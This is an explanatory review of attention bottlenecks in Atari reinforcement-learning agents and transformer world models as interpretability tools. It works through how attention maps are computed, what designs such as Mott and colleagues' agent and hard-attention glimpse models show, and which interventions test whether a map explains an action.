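# Attention bottlenecks in reinforcement-learning agents and transformer world models as interpretability tools

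## What is an attention bottleneck, and why might its map explain an action?

An attention bottleneck is a design for artificial agents in which visual input can affect the choice of action only through an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others. The weights at one moment, drawn over the image, form an attention map, and researchers who build such agents take the map to show what the agent is using. A network that plays a video game from the screen turns about 100,000 numbers per frame into one button press. Training determines the calculations in between, so no programmer can say what any part of them is for, but a bottleneck gives researchers one place narrow enough to inspect.

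### Agents, policies and rewards

The agents come from reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes as the problem facing an agent that learns behaviour through trial and error in a changing environment. Murphy's (2024) overview, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the interaction as a loop. The agent holds an internal state z, its memory of what has happened so far, and a policy π maps that state to an action, a = π(z). The environment sends back an observation, which the agent combines with its old state and its action to form the next state. A reward function scores each action in its situation, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

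Our example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents a version of the game for research, lists four actions (do nothing, fire, right, left), a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels, five lives, and points for each brick according to its colour. An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. Training then makes the actions that led to points more likely, and nobody tells the agent what a ball is. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is travelling, so the agent needs memory of earlier frames to tell, as Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

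### How attention computes its weights

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, a network built almost wholly out of attention. It works with three kinds of vector (a vector is a list of numbers). Every location in the image supplies a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. A query describes what to look for. In some designs the queries come from the image itself; in others, such as the Atari agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, they come from the agent's memory. The mechanism multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is one score per location, high where query and key agree. A function called the softmax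 turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight of location i = exp(score i) / (sum of exp(score) over all locations)

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For many queries at once, Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, since very large scores push the softmax into a region where training has almost no slope to follow.

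Suppose a Breakout screen had only three locations, holding the ball, the paddle and the score counter, with attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is 0.79 times the ball's value plus 0.11 times each of the other two values. If the ball's attention score rises to 4, its weight becomes 0.96.

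The weights are shares of a fixed total, so each weight depends on the number of locations. Mott and colleagues' agent spreads its attention over a grid of 27 by 20, or 540 locations. If the ball scored 2 and every other location scored 0, the ball would get a weight of only 1.4 per cent. It would need a score of about 8.5 to reach 90 per cent. A bright spot on a real map therefore means that location scored much higher than everything else on the screen.

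Attention also produces maps inside world models, which are networks that learn to predict future observations, and often rewards, from past observations and actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines them by this function rather than by architecture, so a world model may predict pixels, compressed features or only rewards. A transformer world model splits its history into tokens, such as image patches, compressed frames and actions, and its attention weights show how much each token draws on each earlier one.

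### Soft and hard attention

The softmax gives soft attention, in which every location keeps some weight because an exponential is never zero. Hard attention selects a few locations and discards the rest. If it could select only one location in the three-part example, it would pass on the ball's full value and nothing from the paddle or the counter. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that uses hard attention in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*. The agent cuts the screen into patches, ranks them by attention, and passes only the top K to a small controller that picks the action.

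Selection makes training harder. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would alter the result. A tiny change in a patch's score usually leaves the ranking and therefore the result unchanged, so gradient descent can't tell how to adjust the score. Tang and colleagues instead used neuroevolution, which tries many variants of a network and builds on those that perform best. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) keeps that approach but selects among proto-objects, regions meant to correspond to things in the scene, instead of arbitrary squares. It also repeats the argument that an agent that must choose what to process leaves a visible record of its choice.

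Designs also differ in where they apply attention. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes bottlenecks that act directly on raw image patches. Other agents, including the one built by Mott and colleagues, process the image through several layers first and apply attention to the resulting features. A feature at one grid location may by then contain information from its neighbours, so the map may not show exactly which part of the image the agent used.

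### Maps built in and maps computed afterwards

Attention maps look much like saliency maps, which are older in this field and work differently. A saliency map is a heat map of how much each region of the input affects the output, and researchers can compute one for any agent after training. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small spot of one frame, run the network again, and record half the squared change in the numbers the policy uses to pick its action. They repeat this at every fifth pixel to build the map.

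An attention map shows the numbers by which the agent multiplied its visual features on the way to an action, so it requires no experiment. This is an advantage over a saliency map, which relies on blurred frames that the game would never draw. Mott and colleagues add that saliency maps cannot reveal a decision that depends on something missing from the frame. However, an attention map by itself does not measure how the features affected the action. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) argues for building interpretability into the agent, and for using a single soft attention mask on the grounds that several attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism, each with its own map) give inconsistent pictures.

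### The argument from the bottleneck

The clearest statement of the argument for treating attention weights as an explanation comes from work on text. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) splits a text classifier into two modules. One extracts a snippet from a document, and the other, trained separately, classifies the document from the snippet alone. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the information the model used, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jain and colleagues argue that the snippet is faithful by construction because the classifier had no other text to work from. This holds however complicated the classifier is, and even if the scores that guided the extraction were themselves poor explanations.

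In an agent with an attention bottleneck, visual input can reach the policy only through the attention step. A location with zero weight adds nothing to that step's output, so its content cannot change the action by being passed on. The map therefore marks an outer limit on what the agent used. Tang and Ha (2020) state in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their hard-attention agent bases its decisions only on the patches it selects. Mott and colleagues claim that their soft-attention mechanism allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent".

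A location outside the map cannot have contributed its content, but a location inside it may have gone unused. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) provides a version of the same guarantee for image classifiers built without a bottleneck. Its method adds noise to the activations inside a trained network and estimates, in bits, an upper bound on the information each image region supplies. A region with zero bits was not needed for the prediction, while one with three bits may or may not have mattered.

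The argument also depends on three conditions, which agents meet to different degrees. First, all the information the policy receives must pass through the bottleneck shown on the map. An agent with memory also acts on earlier frames, so the map for the current frame covers only part of what the policy has received. Second, the bottleneck must block the locations it doesn't attend to. Soft attention never gives a location a weight of exactly zero, so one has to judge which weights are small enough to ignore. Third, each location on the map must represent the part of the image it covers. Jain and colleagues warn that when each position in a network already mixes information from many inputs, attention weights reflect unknown interactions among those inputs, and a heat map drawn over the original input is misleading.

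### Weight, use and reason

Suppose the map is bright over the ball, and the Breakout agent moves its paddle left. An observer might make three claims. The first is that the agent gave the ball most of its attention weight, which describes numbers in the network. The second is that information about the ball affected the move, which is a causal claim. The third is that the agent moved left because the ball was falling to the left, which is a claim about the rule the agent follows. It is very easy to assume that each claim follows from the one before it.

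In *Making Foresight Actionable*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) study a world action model, a robot policy that reads its actions from the hidden states of a video-predicting world model. They note that its attention maps show where the action decoder reads from but do not establish which regions affect the action. In the three-location example, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values are the single numbers 1, 0 and 20, the ball contributes 0.79 to the output and the score counter contributes 2.13, although the counter looks dark on the map. The ball's contribution might also have no effect on the action.

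Even a perfect bottleneck, which shows exactly which inputs a model used, may also fail to show the reason for its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine text classifiers that first select words and then predict from the selected words. They argue that the selecting module could choose an answer by itself and then pick words that signal that answer to the predictor. To check whether this was possible, they trained another network to predict the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one model on IMDB film reviews, the network was right 69 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. Nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the positions, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg say, this result does not prove that it did.

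An Atari agent's attention map can also show what the agent uses without showing why. The Farama Foundation warns that Atari games are entirely deterministic, so an agent can do very well by memorising a sequence of actions. A Breakout agent might use the ball's position only to keep its place in such a sequence. Its map would be bright over the ball and the ball would affect its moves, but it would be wrong to explain those moves by saying that the agent is following the ball.

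Researchers have often used such maps to explain an agent's behaviour without testing the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that relied on saliency maps, counting attention maps as one kind. In all 46, researchers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Of the nine claims based on attention maps, eight offered an explanation and none came with a test.

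### Which experiments test which claim

Anyone with access to the network can check a claim about weight without an experiment, by reading the weights directly. The other two claims require an intervention, which means deliberately changing something and observing what the agent does.

Masking tests whether a model uses part of its input or hidden state by removing or replacing that part and checking whether the output changes. Qiu and colleagues replace one token of the world model's hidden states at a time with zeros or an average value, and measure how much the predicted action changes. The choice of replacement matters because it can add information. Greydanus and colleagues observe that a grey square adds edges and a colour that were not in the image.

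Attention knockout blocks chosen attention links inside a network while leaving its weights and inputs unchanged. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by setting a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. When they cut the links from the last word of a prompt back to the words naming its subject, over a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Knockout thus tests whether information has to travel over a particular link. It also increases the weights of the remaining links. In the small example, blocking the ball changes the weights on the ball, paddle and counter from 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each knockout with controls that block other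 links in the same layers.

A pixel intervention changes the image an agent receives without changing the state of the game. Mott and colleagues, for example, pasted an extra fish into the picture of a submarine game. This tests whether the agent uses the altered part of the image, and it can lend some support to a proposed reason for an action if that reason predicts a particular response, such as turning to shoot the fish. However, the altered image may be impossible in the game, and Atrey and colleagues caution that the network's behaviour on such images may not be well defined.

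A game-state intervention changes the game's variables and has the game draw the new image. Of the four methods, it most directly tests a proposed reason for an action, because a reason implies how the agent would act in other situations. If the agent moves left because the ball is falling to the left, it should move right in an otherwise identical game where the ball falls to the right. An agent replaying a memorised sequence might still move left. Keeping the rest of the game identical is difficult, because the ball, paddle and bricks all affect one another, and moving one object can easily alter more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, a term borrowed from the literature on causal modelling.

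## How do agents with soft attention work, and what have researchers read from their maps?

*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) describes an early Atari agent with soft attention. The agent builds on the deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. It adds a memory, an LSTM (long short-term memory) network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The agent turns each frame of 84 by 84 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 locations, each described by 256 numbers. A small attention network scores the 49 locations using their contents and the LSTM's state from the previous step, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The LSTM receives only the weighted sum of the locations, again 256 numbers, and the agent uses the LSTM's new state to estimate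 the reward for each action.

The results were uneven. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that shoots fish, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen, the soft-attention agent averaged 7,263 points at its best, against 1,284 for the plain deep Q-network. On Breakout it averaged 11, against 241. Sorokin and colleagues suspected that they had trained the memory on sequences that were too short, but longer sequences did not close the gap. They still present their Breakout maps as showing that the agent can focus on the path of the ball. That may well be true, but an agent can evidently put its attention weight on the ball and still play very badly. In Seaquest, they read a sequence of maps as the agent watching the oxygen indicator and then, as the submarine rose, the submarine itself.

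### The agent of Mott and colleagues, step by step

Mott and colleagues kept the general design, in which the agent's memory determines where it attends and the result is passed on as a weighted sum, but changed most of the components.

Each frame first enters a vision core. Two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, reduce it to the grid of 27 by 20 locations. A convolutional LSTM then combines the grid with its own state from the previous step. Unlike an ordinary LSTM, it keeps its memory as a grid, so each location can hold information about movement. The vision core loses fine detail because neighbouring grid locations lie eight pixels apart. Each location draws on an overlapping square of the current frame, about 36 pixels across, and, through the convolutional LSTM, on what its neighbours held one step earlier.

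The core gives each location 128 numbers. Eight of them form the key and the other 120 form the value. To both, the agent appends the same 64 numbers describing the location's position on the grid. This spatial basis never changes. Its entries are products of waves running down and across the screen, for example

S(i, j) = cos(πui / 27) × cos(πvj / 20)

for row i, column j and frequencies u and v. Slow waves place a location roughly and fast ones place it more exactly, much as the hour and minute hands together fix a time. The agent needs the basis because a weighted sum comes out the same wherever on the grid its parts were. With the basis appended, a key has 72 entries and a value has 184.

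Next come the queries. A second, ordinary LSTM serves as the agent's main memory and produces its actions. A small network turns this memory's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers. The queries contain nothing from the current frame, so the agent settles what to look for before the frame arrives, and the keys then determine where it finds it. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention. Each query q produces its own map through its own attention head:

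score(i, j) = sum over l of q(l) × K(i, j, l)

K holds the keys with the basis appended. The softmax turns the scores into the map's weights, A(i, j), which depend only on the differences between scores. The weights sum to one even when a query matches nothing on the screen, so the map is never blank.

Each head then returns an answer vector, whose entry c is

answer(c) = sum over i, j of A(i, j) × V(i, j, c)

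with V holding the values and the basis. This step discards the layout of the scene. If a head divides its weight equally between two enemies, its answer holds the average of their contents and the average of their position codes. Mott and colleagues describe the sum as a severe bottleneck that pushes the agent to form maps in which little gets blurred together. In the examples they plot, some heads concentrate on a few locations and others spread out. A spread-out head need not lose everything, because different objects can use different entries of the value.

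The four answers contain 736 numbers in total, less than 1% as many as the frame. The agent feeds them into its main memory along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. It then uses the memory's new state to compute the policy and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. The value estimate helps in training but does not choose the action. Both the policy and the value estimate depend on the same four maps, so a bright region may matter only to the value estimate.

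### What the bottleneck costs in play

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. They scaled scores so that random play is 0 per cent and a human tester's score is 100 per cent. The attention agents had a median score of 407.1 per cent, compared with 284.5 per cent for the feedforward baseline, a deeper network without attention, and 45.0 per cent for that same network with an LSTM added.

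The attention agent's scores vary widely around the median. It reached 9,922 per cent on Asterix and 7,563 per cent on Demon Attack, but fell below the human score on 15 games, with 2.1 per cent on Battle Zone and zero on Venture. It beat the feedforward baseline on 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on five. Some losses were large. On Chopper Command, the attention agent scored 12.3 per cent and the baseline scored 5,885 per cent.

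In comments published by NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, one reviewer found such losses puzzling and argued that the agent could always attend uniformly and should then do at least as well as the baseline. But uniform attention is a poor fallback in this design because it returns the average of 540 locations, which loses the information about which object was where.

To test whether the queries have to come from memory, Mott and colleagues trained two altered agents on seven games. One uses learned queries that stay the same in every frame. The other has no queries and weights each location by the length of its key, so its attention map depends only on the vision core's output.

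| Game (per cent of human score) | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | Key length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6 | 225.7 | 547.5 |
| Asteroids | 541.1 | 88.0 | 126.4 |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9 | 285.3 | 334.1 |
| Enduro | 274.7 | 274.8 | 274.5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3 | 198.4 | 199.6 |
| Seaquest | 28.2 | 1,435.9 | 49.4 |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8 | 1,798.1 | 2,395.2 |

They report medians of 541.1 per cent for the original design, 274.7 for fixed queries and 274.5 for key length. They describe significant drops on six of the seven games, but the three agents are level on Enduro, so the original design leads on only five. Fixed queries did far better on Seaquest, and they suggest this is because enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the game needs little sequential decision-making. However, the original design scored 546.5 per cent on Seaquest in their 57-game results and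 only 28.2 in this comparison. Since results for the same design differ that much, chance in training could account for much of the fixed-query agent's lead.

Another reviewer pointed out that queries from memory can both reflect the state of the task and change over time. To separate these two advantages, the reviewer asked for an agent whose attention changes with the time step alone. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked for some of the suggested experiments to go into the final paper. The preprint contains no such agent, so it doesn't show which advantage produced the higher scores. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* nevertheless credits the design with surpassing bottom-up attention and generalising better to unseen game configurations. The first claim rests on five games, and the main support for the second is a test with a fish pasted into Seaquest.

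Attempts to rebuild the agent provide little evidence about its original scores. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a reimplementation for a reproducibility challenge but gives no results. George (2021), in *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, found that a version of the agent played Enduro reasonably well but could not learn the long-term dependencies in Breakout or Pac-Man. George trained for 60 million steps on those two games, while Mott and colleagues trained the agents in their seven-game comparison for 2 billion, so this is weak evidence against the original scores. George then replaced the main memory with a transformer. The new agent played well, but its attention maps "did not explain agent's actions well enough". A later design based on a vision transformer, which splits the image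 into patches, played well and produced clearer maps.

### Players, paths and trip wires

Mott and colleagues overlay each attention head's map on the game frames and describe patterns that recur across games. They concede that the maps may not fully explain a decision. Their evidence for most of the patterns is a selection of frames and videos.

The most common pattern is tracking. In most games, at least one head is bright over the player's character, and others are bright over enemies, power-ups and the score. The researchers conclude that the agent has learned to attend to whatever matters for the task. However, the maps only show where the attention weights are high, and the researchers judge what matters from their own knowledge of the rules. A bright area may have little to do with the action in the game. For example, the score display doesn't help the agent dodge enemies, and Mott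 and colleagues suggest that the agent uses it to estimate value.

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, both played in mazes seen from above, the bright region of the attention map extends from the player along the corridors. When a ghost blocks the way, another corridor lights up or the player changes route. Mott and colleagues interpret this as forward planning, in which the agent scans possible paths and chooses a safe or rewarding one. But the corridors also contain the ghosts and pellets, so an agent that only checked its surroundings for ghosts, without comparing routes, would produce much the same map. The blur test by Mott and colleagues also links the far-reaching head to the value estimate, which makes it less likely that this head selects the route.

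The most specific interpretation is that the agent uses some bright spots in its attention map as trip wires, acting when an object crosses them. In Space Invaders, two bright spots accompany the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one of them, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, attention is first spread around the ball, then narrows to a small region on its path. Once the ball crosses that region, the paddle moves towards the ball. According to Mott and colleagues, the agent has learned how much time it needs to react and places the spot far enough away to allow for this.

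That is a causal claim, but the frames show only that the ball crosses the bright region before the paddle moves. A falling ball crosses every point on its path shortly before the paddle has to meet it, so any bright spot on that path would look like a trip wire. Mott and colleagues don't report how often a crossing preceded a move, or how often the agent moved without one. A better test would make the ball skip the bright region and check whether the paddle still moved on time.

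### Telling "what" from "where"

Because each query has a part that meets the content of the keys and a part that meets the spatial basis, every score is a sum of two terms:

what(i, j) = sum of q × K over the 8 content entries

where(i, j) = sum of q × S over the 64 position entries

An agent could therefore look for ghosts anywhere by setting the position part of a query to zero, or inspect one corner of the screen by setting the content part to zero. It could also mix the two and look for enemies at the top left. To see which it does, Mott and colleagues compute

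D(i, j) = what(i, j) − where(i, j), limited to the range from −log 10 to log 10

C(i, j) = D(i, j) × A(i, j)

and colour the map red where C is positive, blue where it is negative and white where the two terms balance. The limit, about 2.3, corresponds to one term contributing ten times as much as the other to the weight before normalisation. Multiplying by A keeps the colour to places that received attention.

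They apply this to Enduro, a racing game, and describe three of the four heads. The first starts as a mixture while it scans the horizon for cars, then turns red once it follows them. The second is mostly blue and stays on the stretch of road ahead of the player's car. They call this a trip wire that moves with the car. The third is mostly red and covers the player's car and the score.

This reading has better support than the others because it comes from the terms of the calculation itself. But the colours can mislead, because each one reflects the difference between the two terms at a single location, while the softmax weights depend only on differences between locations. Suppose two locations both have a "what" term of 5, and their "where" terms are 2 and 0. The equal "what" terms cancel, so the weights of 0.88 and 0.12 depend on position alone. Yet at the location with the larger weight,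 D is 3, which is over the limit, so the formula colours it fully red. To tell which term determines where a head attends, one would have to look at how each term varies across the screen.

### Masks in place of a weighted sum

Later designers wanted maps without such a severe loss of layout. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) inserted a small attention module after the convolutional layers of a standard Atari network. The module gives each location a positive weight, ln(1 + eˣ), and multiplies the location's features by it. The weights do not have to sum to one, so locations do not compete for weight. The later layers receive the whole grid with its layout intact.

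The name refers to the finding that the agent could produce maps without playing worse. Over five training runs per game, it averaged 624 on Breakout, against 618 for the same network without the module, and 6,634 against 6,949 on Beam Rider. Adding a sum over locations lowered the averages on all six games, to 520 on Breakout and 3,356 on Beam Rider. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the sum loses the positions of objects such as the ball and paddle. But their version of Sorokin and colleagues' agent, which lacks the memory and was trained differently, also sums over locations and averaged 601 on Breakout. The sum alone therefore can't explain why the 2015 agent scored only 11.

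Soft attention lacks the guarantee that made a bottleneck attractive, because a dark area on the map may still have influenced the action. Every location passes through at some strength, and the next layer can amplify a feature that the attention module has reduced. For example, a weight of 0.1 followed by a weight of 10 leaves the feature unchanged.

The map's readability also depends on where the attention module is placed and how large an area each location covers. When Nikulin and colleagues moved the module to just after the first convolutional layer, scores stayed about the same but the images became less coherent. With a module after every layer, the combined images were very blurry. Their Dense variant, in which each location covers a smaller area, produced crisp maps but averaged only 866 on Beam Rider, about an eighth of the standard network's score.

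Their Breakout maps show how much interpretation can depend on the architecture. Skilled players dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around above them. The Dense agent's map brightened at the end of the tunnel as soon as it was complete, which the researchers took to suggest that the agent regarded shooting through it as a good strategy. The Sparse agent also dug tunnels, but its map stayed bright over the upper part of the screen even after the ball had gone elsewhere. They speculate that this agent has no concept of a tunnel and simply aims wherever it has already broken through. Either explanation might be right for either agent. In Seaquest, their maps brightened at the lower left as soon as a few pixels of a target appeared, and the agent turned and shot it, but the maps did not respond to targets near the top.

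Nikulin and colleagues went beyond selected frames and compared their maps with recordings of where human players looked. One of their measures rescales each map to an average of zero and takes its mean value at the points people looked at, so chance is zero. They conclude that every model beat chance and none was clearly best, but on this measure the Dense agent scored below chance on Ms. Pac-Man (−0.136) and Space Invaders (−0.230). On Breakout it matched human gaze much better than the Sparse agent did (1.385 against 0.510) but played worse. Agreement with human gaze measures only plausibility, since an agent may play well by using things people ignore. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead derives attention maps from human play, checks them against eye-tracking and uses them to guide agents as they learn.

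The problem that one map serves both the action and the value estimate prompted another design. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built Mask-Attention A3C on a training method, A3C, whose network has one branch for the policy and another for the value estimate. Each branch gets its own mask, with a weight between 0 and 1 for every location, and multiplies its features by it:

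masked features = features × mask

In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when oxygen ran low, and the submarine rose. After the refill, the mask no longer highlighted the gauge. The value mask covered the whole gauge when it was full and shrank as the oxygen ran down, while the value estimate fell. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask marks what contributes to the current action and the value mask marks what the game's rewards depend on. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value mask shrank as the pellets disappeared, which they interpret as a sign that the agent recognises pellets as the source of points. The shrinking fits that interpretation, but it would also fit a mask that responds to anything drawn on the maze.

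The agent with both masks averaged 6,702 on Seaquest, compared with 2,728 for the same network without masks, and only the masked agent learned to refill its oxygen. It scored slightly lower than the unmasked network on Breakout and Beam Rider and higher on the other three games tested. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each design, so one lucky run might account for part of the Seaquest gain.

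Unlike most designers of such agents, Itaya and colleagues tested whether the policy mask matters. They replaced each weight m with 1 − m, which suppresses the bright areas of the mask and boosts the dark ones. The average score on Breakout fell from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 of random play, and scores on every other game fell by more than 90 per cent. The network clearly depends on its mask. But inversion makes both changes at once and gives the later layers combinations that never occurred in training, so the collapse doesn't show that the bright objects were the reason for any given move. Itaya and colleagues also altered the game image by pasting in a fish and, separately, a full oxygen gauge. With the false gauge in view, the submarine kept rising for two frames and then went down again, which is much more direct evidence that the agent uses the gauge.

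### A map for every action

The maps so far show what went into a decision as a whole. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, wanted to see what counted for and against each possible action. Their agent estimates the value V of the current situation and, for each action a, an advantage Adv(a), which measures how much better or worse that action is than the others. It combines them as

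Q(a) = V + Adv(a) − average of Adv over all actions

and takes the action with the highest Q. If V is 10 and three actions have advantages of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the Q-values are 8, 9 and 13.

A transformer encoder processes a 7 by 7 grid of image features and outputs V. A decoder computes the advantages using one learned query per action. Each query attends to the encoder's output, producing a separate map for each action, such as "left" or "right". The queries start out the same in every frame, as in the fixed-query agent that Mott and colleagues found weaker on five games. In tests on 17 Atari games, the design beat Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, on relatively simple games such as Breakout and Bowling, but did worse on harder ones such as Seaquest. When Itaya and colleagues also trained it to imitate the estimates of an already trained Rainbow agent, it beat Rainbow on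 Seaquest too.

In one Breakout frame, the map for "right" was bright to the right of the paddle and the map for "left" was bright to its left. The researchers infer that the agent knows where each action will take the paddle. In a later frame, when the ball was close, all the maps were bright over the paddle, and brighter for actions with higher Q-values. For Seaquest, they report that the map for "up and right" was bright over a fish at the upper left, and the map for "down and right" over a fish at the lower left. They conclude that the agent attends to the fish it would move towards, but by their description both fish were on the left, so only the vertical direction matches.

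A more basic problem with drawing these maps over the screen is that the encoder is designed to let all 49 locations exchange information before the decoder reads them. By then, the location to the right of the paddle may hold information about the ball, the bricks or the paddle itself. Jain and colleagues warned against drawing heat maps over the original input in this situation. The encoder's attention is also not a bottleneck, because a bypass adds each location's original features back in. Itaya and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed the picture or the attention to check an interpretation of a map.

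### Soft attention in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly changed how agents learn attention or what they use it for. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) replaces the free-form map with a single smooth oval region described by five numbers. The agent learns where to put the oval by comparing how different placements affect its rewards. The oval is easy to read, but it can't mark two distant enemies without also covering the space between them. *A3RNN* (2025), a model for robots, makes queries from the previous state of an LSTM, as Mott and colleagues did. It combines them with queries from the current image, so the robot can respond both to what it expects and to what stands out.

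*Attention from Action, for Action* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Seeker, a system in which a robot policy learns where to look only by predicting the next action, without labels for the relevant regions. Seeker learns from demonstrations rather than rewards. Its main aim is to learn from less data, since a policy that receives only the relevant part of the image has less to process.

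Researchers have also used attention maps as evidence about how agents cooperate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies agents that must work with partners they did not train with. In a foraging game with several equally good apples, the combined attention map of two agents trained with the paper's new method is bright over one apple. Two agents trained with an older method, Other-Play, attend to different regions, which the paper interprets as a failure to establish a common target. The maps show that the new agents' attention weights coincide, but not whether the shared apple is what brings the agents together. Researchers could test this by removing that apple and checking whether both agents change course.

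## How do agents with hard attention work, and is what they discard really unused?

An agent with hard attention first chooses which locations to keep, and that choice may depend on parts of the screen that the attention map leaves dark. Those dark areas may therefore have affected the action, as they may in a soft-attention map, even though a hard-attention map ought to be easier to read.

### Learning where to look

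The basic design comes from Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*. Their agent never receives a whole frame at full resolution. At each step it takes a glimpse, a small crop around one point, and a network combines the crop with the point's coordinates. A recurrent network then updates its memory:

memory(t) = f(memory(t − 1), glimpse(t))

From the updated memory, the agent chooses both its action in the game and the point for its next glimpse.

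Mnih and colleagues tested the agent on Catch, a game with a 24 by 24 screen. A single-pixel ball falls from the top, bouncing off the sides, and the agent earns a point if its two-pixel paddle is underneath when the ball lands. The best agent caught the ball about 85 per cent of the time. It had learned to track the ball near the bottom of the screen, although it was rewarded only for catches.

Even here, the agent doesn't completely discard what lies outside the crop. Each glimpse consists of three squares centred on the same point, 6, 12 and 24 pixels wide, and the agent shrinks the larger two to 6 by 6. The largest is as wide as the screen, so a glimpse at the centre covers the whole screen, with each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduced to one number. Mnih and colleagues point out that the agent needs the ball in the smallest, sharpest square to know its exact position. It can still get a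 rough position when the ball is well outside that square. A map that marked only the sharpest square would therefore understate what the agent received.

Plain gradient descent can't teach an agent where to look. The agent receives only the pixels at the point it chose, so nothing in the calculation tells it how the score would have changed had it looked elsewhere. Mnih and colleagues therefore treat looking as an action and train it with a reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE. The agent picks points partly at random and then adjusts its parameters in proportion to

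gradient of log(probability of the choice) × (R − b)

where R is the reward that followed and b is the reward the agent expected. If the agent usually catches half the balls, b is 0.5. A catch gives R − b = 0.5 and makes every look in that game more likely, while a miss gives −0.5 and makes each of them less likely. A single number thus grades all the looks and moves in a game, including the useless ones, and the estimates are noisy. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) proposes ways to reduce this noise.

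That noise may be one reason why hard attention did poorly in an early Atari agent. Sorokin and colleagues built a hard version of their 2015 agent. Like the soft version, it scores all 49 locations, but it treats the weights as probabilities, draws one location, and passes only that location's features to the memory. To make training easier, they started from the image layers of a trained soft agent and used the soft weighted sum half the time. The hard agent still scored lower on four of five games. In Seaquest its best average was 3,005 points, less than half the soft agent's, and it never learned to bring the submarine up for oxygen. In Breakout it scored 20, a little more than the soft agent but far below the network without attention. Sorokin and colleagues think the Seaquest agent failed because such training tends to settle on a mediocre strategy.

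The two designs also differ in how much of the frame can affect the choice of location. Sorokin and colleagues' hard-attention agent must process the contents of all 49 locations to pick one, while Mnih and colleagues' agent picks its next point from memory alone, before the next frame arrives.

### Glimpses in recent agents

In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) compare two dozen models that process images in a series of glimpses. They observe that the 2014 design already had all the components newer models use. Most of these models classify or label still images, but a few recent ones are used for control.

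*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* (Shang and Ryoo, 2023) describes an Atari agent with one policy for pressing buttons and another for placing a square window on the screen. The agent gets an extra reward when a separate network can tell, from two successive views, which button it pressed. This reward improves scores but makes the window's position harder to interpret. In Boxing and Freeway, the window tends to follow the player's character or another object of interest. Views that include the character usually best reveal which button the agent pressed, so the extra reward could keep the window there even if the button-pressing policy had little use for it.

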